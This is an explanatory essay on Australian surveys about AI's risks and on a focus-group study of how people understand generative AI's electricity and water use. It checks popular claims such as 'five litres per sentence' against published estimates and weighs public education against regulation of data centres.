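Talbot Mills found that 46% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Two months later the Lowy Institute, a think tank, found that 64% did. Talbot Mills allowed the answer "unsure", which 21% chose, while the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) offered only risks or benefits. The share choosing benefits was almost the same, at 33% for Talbot Mills and 34% for the Lowy Institute, so it seems that most undecided people choose risks when they have to pick a side. Opinion may also have become slightly more negative between the surveys.

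The trend within the Lowy series is more trustworthy because the question stayed the same. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) puts the latest figure, from November, at 65%, up from 52% in 2024. Australians became warier of AI while more of them were getting used to the tools, which is hard to explain if use is a sign of trust.

In the surveys, too, people tended to place the worst harms elsewhere. In January 2026, 54% of adults told Talbot Mills that AI would replace more jobs than it created, but only 26% of those in paid work thought their own job was at risk. Some workers may be right on both counts, since a plumber, for example, could keep his job while office jobs disappeared. Many adults had also encountered harms more directly, with 59% having seen an image or video in the previous six months without knowing whether it was real.

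People may not have settled views when they answer even well-designed questions. *Australian public understandings of artificial intelligence* (2022) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,019 adults, conducted before ChatGPT was released. Most thought they knew little about AI, though many could explain plausibly what it was. The researchers asked for people's views more than once, giving them information about AI during the survey, and many changed their answers. Political orientation, income and social class made little difference to this pattern. Using generative AI since then does not seem to have made Australians feel like experts. In the ANU survey, 6.6% said they understood it very well, while 45.7% said they had only a basic understanding.

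## What do Australians know about AI's environmental costs, and what should public engagement do?

Australians in a study published in 2026 generally knew that generative AI uses a lot of electricity and water, but few had connected this with their own use of AI. The study, "Just One Prompt Is Enough to Kill a Tree", is named after one of the claims participants remembered. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs* (2026), researchers ran online focus groups with adults from diverse backgrounds, in cities and regional areas. The groups combined discussion, pictures and creative exercises about the future.

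The centre quotes Lupton on the findings but does not give the journal, any co-authors, the number of participants or the dates. The University of Canberra's *Study Findings from University of New South Wales Sydney Broaden Understanding* (2026), a record of press coverage, lists the article under Lupton's name. Bailey-Charteris's conference abstract, *Public Understandings of AI*, describes creative workshops on the same subject in mid-2025, and these were probably the same groups.

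If so, the sessions took place at about the same time as the wider research on generative AI that she and Lupton published in *Big Data & Society*. Neither Bailey-Charteris nor the centre says whether the two studies share participants, so their findings may not be independent confirmation of each other.

### A tiny thing in your phone

When someone sends ChatGPT a question from their phone, the phone passes it to a data centre, a building full of computers that work out the answer. These computers use electricity and give off heat, and many data centres use water for cooling. The phone itself barely warms up, so the user has little reason to think about the electricity or water.

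Participants had learned about AI's electricity and water use from news reports and social media, and mostly thought of the impacts as distant and abstract. Many had never considered the scale of data centres or the industry's e-waste (discarded electronics). "I always think of it as a tiny thing in your phone," one said, adding that the connection seemed obvious now.

The researchers had asked about the environment directly, so it is less surprising that participants knew something about it. Few people bring the subject up when they talk about generative AI more generally. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 11.6% of participants mentioned environmental concerns when giving their opinions on generative AI's impact, and even this was more than earlier research had suggested.

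Ignorance of data centres appears to be common in Britain too. Compare the Cloud's *89% of UK adults know little about data centres* reports a March 2026 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,507 adults by SEC Newgate, a corporate affairs consultancy. In the survey, 89% said they knew little or nothing about data centres, and 14% had never heard the term.

During the Australian sessions, the researchers showed pictures of server farms, e-waste dumps and supply chains. Participants' views then changed quickly, and the ADM+S Centre calls the speed of that change one of the study's most significant findings. Several said they had reconsidered how often they used generative AI, particularly for tasks they called "trivial" or "unnecessary".

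The pictures probably taught people something, since a person who has never thought about data centres will learn that they exist from a photograph of one. The change in attitude is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the pictures, and a dump of broken circuit boards is likely to prompt a particular reaction. Participants also gave their reactions to the researchers who had shown them the pictures, in front of the rest of the group. Bailey-Charteris's abstract suggests that the team had a firm view beforehand, since she describes the exercises as a chance to imagine futures "beyond extractive logics".

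According to Construction Management's *Sorry, what's a data centre?*, the consultancy SEC Newgate shifted opinion in the opposite direction by giving respondents a fact sheet on what data centres do and what they need to operate. The sheet explained that email, online banking and streaming depend on them. Respondents then viewed data centres more favourably, although the change came mainly from people who were already neutral or positive. People who know little about a subject will apparently move towards whatever view the material supports, so a shift in one session doesn't show what they would think after hearing both sides.

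People who say they will use ChatGPT less may not do so. The researchers do not appear to have checked what participants did afterwards, and other evidence gives little reason for optimism. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* cites earlier work in which tools that made people aware of generative AI's environmental impact had little effect on how much they used it. In *Environmental Awareness and Perceived Responsibility Regarding Generative AI*, students who used generative AI frequently were more aware of its impact than others but found it hard to stop. O'Brien (2026), in *Environmental researchers know the impact of AI*, observes that even academics are using AI more for research, although they know about its footprint.

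A better test would record how many prompts people sent in the month before and the month after they saw the pictures, and compare the change with that of people who saw none. Researchers could also show people the information when they are deciding whether to send a prompt. *Pausing for Reflection* (2026) is about "design friction", which here means telling people about AI's environmental impact while they are using a system.

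### Is one prompt enough to kill a tree?

Participants were more likely to remember vivid comparisons than other information. The centre gives two examples, the tree and a claim that generating one sentence with a chatbot is "like pouring five litres of water down the drain", and both are wrong by a very wide margin.

Estimates compiled at glia.ca (2026), citing Google and the French AI company Mistral, range from 0.3 to 45 millilitres of water per chatbot query. Five litres is about 110 times the higher figure and nearly 17,000 times the lower one, and most chatbot answers are longer than one sentence. An older estimate, which the student news outlet UOWTV repeated in June 2025, was about 500 millilitres for 20 to 50 prompts, or 10 to 25 millilitres each. Electricity use is also small. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, enough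 to run a 1,000-watt microwave for just under a second.

The claim about the tree is harder to check because it isn't clear how a prompt would kill one. It may mean that a prompt emits as much carbon dioxide as a tree absorbs in a year. Annahar's *The environmental price of a generative prompt* compares the roughly 500 tonnes of emissions from training a model with 25,000 to 30,000 trees, which implies 17 to 20 kilograms per tree. According to glia.ca, sending 50 prompts a day for a year has about the same carbon and water footprint as one beef burger. If the burger accounts for 3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, each prompt accounts for about 0.16 grams. Matching what one tree absorbs in a year would then take more than 100,000 prompts, or about six years at 50 a day.

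Annahar's comparison was for training a whole model, which companies do once, so the environmental impact is spread over an enormous number of prompts. Someone who half-remembers such a figure could easily attach it to a single prompt, though there is no evidence that the participants' claim arose this way.

The low figures also call for caution. Companies that sell AI produce many of them, and a researcher told UOWTV that large technology companies were withholding data that outsiders needed to check the impact. Durham University's *Generative AI* points out that counting only the electricity used by a query leaves out the environmental impact of training the model and of building, running and eventually decommissioning the data centre. But even if the true water figure were ten times glia.ca's highest estimate, five litres a sentence would still be more than ten times too high.

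Google's analysis also left out video. Joshi, in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, argues that the company can clearly measure the energy its image and video tools use and has chosen not to publish it. The omission matters because generating video uses far more resources than generating text. According to glia.ca, an hour of AI video uses 340 to 3,400 litres of water. The five litres that participants remembered is far too high for a sentence of text, but at those rates it would be reasonable for a clip of 5 to 53 seconds.

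A false comparison can therefore lead people to change the wrong habit. Suppose someone gives up ten trivial text prompts a day after hearing that each uses five litres of water. She expects to save 50 litres a day, but on glia.ca's figures she saves less than half a litre, and possibly only a teaspoonful. If she keeps making AI videos of her dog, she may use far more water than she has saved. If she later learns that the five-litre claim was false, she may also stop believing accurate claims about AI's environmental costs.

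The centre concluded that communication about AI should make its environmental impacts "more visible, embodied and relatable". It offered the tree and the five litres as examples of what people remember, without mentioning that both were wrong. Lupton's team can reasonably report what participants said without correcting it, as she generally does, but a recommendation for public education needs to meet a higher standard. The groups showed that people remember vivid comparisons, but that doesn't mean these ones are good to teach.

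An accurate comparison can also mislead people. The burger comparison covers only one person's text prompts, but it may convince someone that AI's environmental impact is nothing to worry about. Data centres of all kinds could use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly 3% of the world's total, according to an International Energy Agency figure that glia.ca reproduces. Total use can keep growing even as each prompt uses less energy. If a prompt needed a tenth as much energy but people and their software sent 30 times as many, the total would triple.

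Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, describes two groups of well-informed commentators who seem to contradict each other. One tells people to be more mindful about using AI, and the other tells them their own use is too small to matter. On the figures above, the second group is right about people who send ordinary text prompts, but a new data centre could still strain the local water supply.

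### The explainer and the collages

Lupton thinks people need what she calls critical AI literacy, which means understanding the industry, interests and physical infrastructure behind AI as well as how to use it. Courses that only teach people to write better prompts would not provide it. Two frameworks for teaching AI literacy reviewed in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* didn't mention environmental impacts.

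Her most direct contribution is *Generative AI Explainer* (Lupton, 2026), a free zine, or small home-made magazine, that sets out the technologies and infrastructure that make up generative AI. She published it on 25 May 2026, the day the ADM+S Centre announced the findings on the environment. The guide addresses a need that the focus groups revealed, since many participants had no picture of the infrastructure. A short quiz before and after reading could show whether it changes what people know.

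In *Visualising Generative AI with Collage*, Lupton (2026) describes making collages by combining screenshots of phrases about generative AI from academic articles, news reports and activists' writing with her own photographs and old images from public archives. She was inspired by Better Images of AI, an initiative that asks image-makers to stop depicting AI as a humanoid robot, a glowing brain or a kind of magic. One collage includes a poem made partly from people's accounts of living through bushfires and floods.

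Lupton openly takes sides. She writes of the "exploitative and extractive ethos" of the big AI companies and describes remixing images as a form of resistance. In October 2026 she published an essay about this method in the journal *AI and Ethics*. According to its abstract, which the ADM+S Centre reproduces, she wanted to unsettle the stock images people are used to, not to portray AI more realistically.

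This is a good aim for art, but it causes problems when the same pictures illustrate research findings. The centre's announcement of the environmental study includes one of Lupton's collages, which shows three black servers pouring dark smoke into a Japanese landscape of hills and flowers. Servers don't emit smoke, although the power stations that supply them may. Lupton says data centres are often built in pristine environments, but according to the centre's own text, most of Australia's 270 or more are in Sydney and Melbourne. A reader who had never seen a data centre could form a strong impression that is wrong in much the same way as the five litres.

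### The data centre submission

Lupton has also tried to influence regulation through a submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into data centres. She wrote it with Bailey-Charteris and four others, led by Lina Przhedetsky of the University of Melbourne. According to APO's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, a page in an online library of policy research, they want the state to treat data centres as major infrastructure and hold them publicly accountable over their whole life. Their nine recommendations aim to strengthen regulatory oversight, environmental protection and outcomes in the public interest, but the page doesn't list them individually.

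The focus groups could support hardly any of this. People who had never thought about data centres before the session can't tell a parliament how to license them, and the groups' reactions to the pictures don't show how much water a site should be allowed to use. The case for the framework has to rest on planning law, engineering and measurements of data centres' effects on their surroundings. Lupton had already looked at some of that evidence with Ella Butler in a review of research on generative AI and the natural environment, which the ADM+S Centre released. The review covered carbon emissions, energy, water and the use of AI in conservation.

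The submission is also part of a wider programme that had policy aims from the start. The focus groups are part of the ADM+S Centre's project *ADM, Ecosystems and Multispecies Relationships*, whose researchers plan a "playbook" that will consider how Australia could require environmental impact assessments for automated systems. The focus groups support a more modest recommendation, that anyone explaining AI's environmental impact to Australians should begin with what a data centre is.

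### Education or regulation?

Public education helps the environment only if people act on what they learn, and individuals can do only so much. Forsyth (2025), in *Is concern about sustainability a good reason not to use Generative AI?*, reports the view of two *MIT Technology Review* journalists that light use of AI is no worse than other online activities, but that building AI into everyday software could multiply its environmental effect. Participants in the other mid-2025 study already felt powerless to avoid generative AI, and teaching them that each prompt does damage might only make them feel guilty.

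Regulators can act on things that users can't, such as where a data centre goes, what powers it and how much water it takes. They can also require companies to publish figures. Australia has started to act. In July 2026, The Fifth Estate's *On AI and the slow, now fast, wake up call* reported on a new national plan to manage the energy, water and land that AI infrastructure uses.

Still, regulation depends on somebody understanding the subject. In SEC Newgate's research, only 22% of British councillors on planning committees, who vote on data centre applications, said they were familiar with them. Residents can't take much part in such decisions either if they think AI is a tiny thing in their phones. In a report on where Britain should put data centres, Peeroo and Wolf (2026) recommend involving communities earlier, paying for independent public scrutiny, and making developers' commitments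 enforceable.

The better argument for critical AI literacy is about people as citizens, not customers. People who understand data centres may not send fewer prompts, but they can ask a developer where the water will come from and judge whether the answer makes sense. To do that they need reliable figures, and they currently depend largely on what companies choose to release. Requiring companies to report energy and water use separately for text, images and video would help them more than another comparison with a tree.
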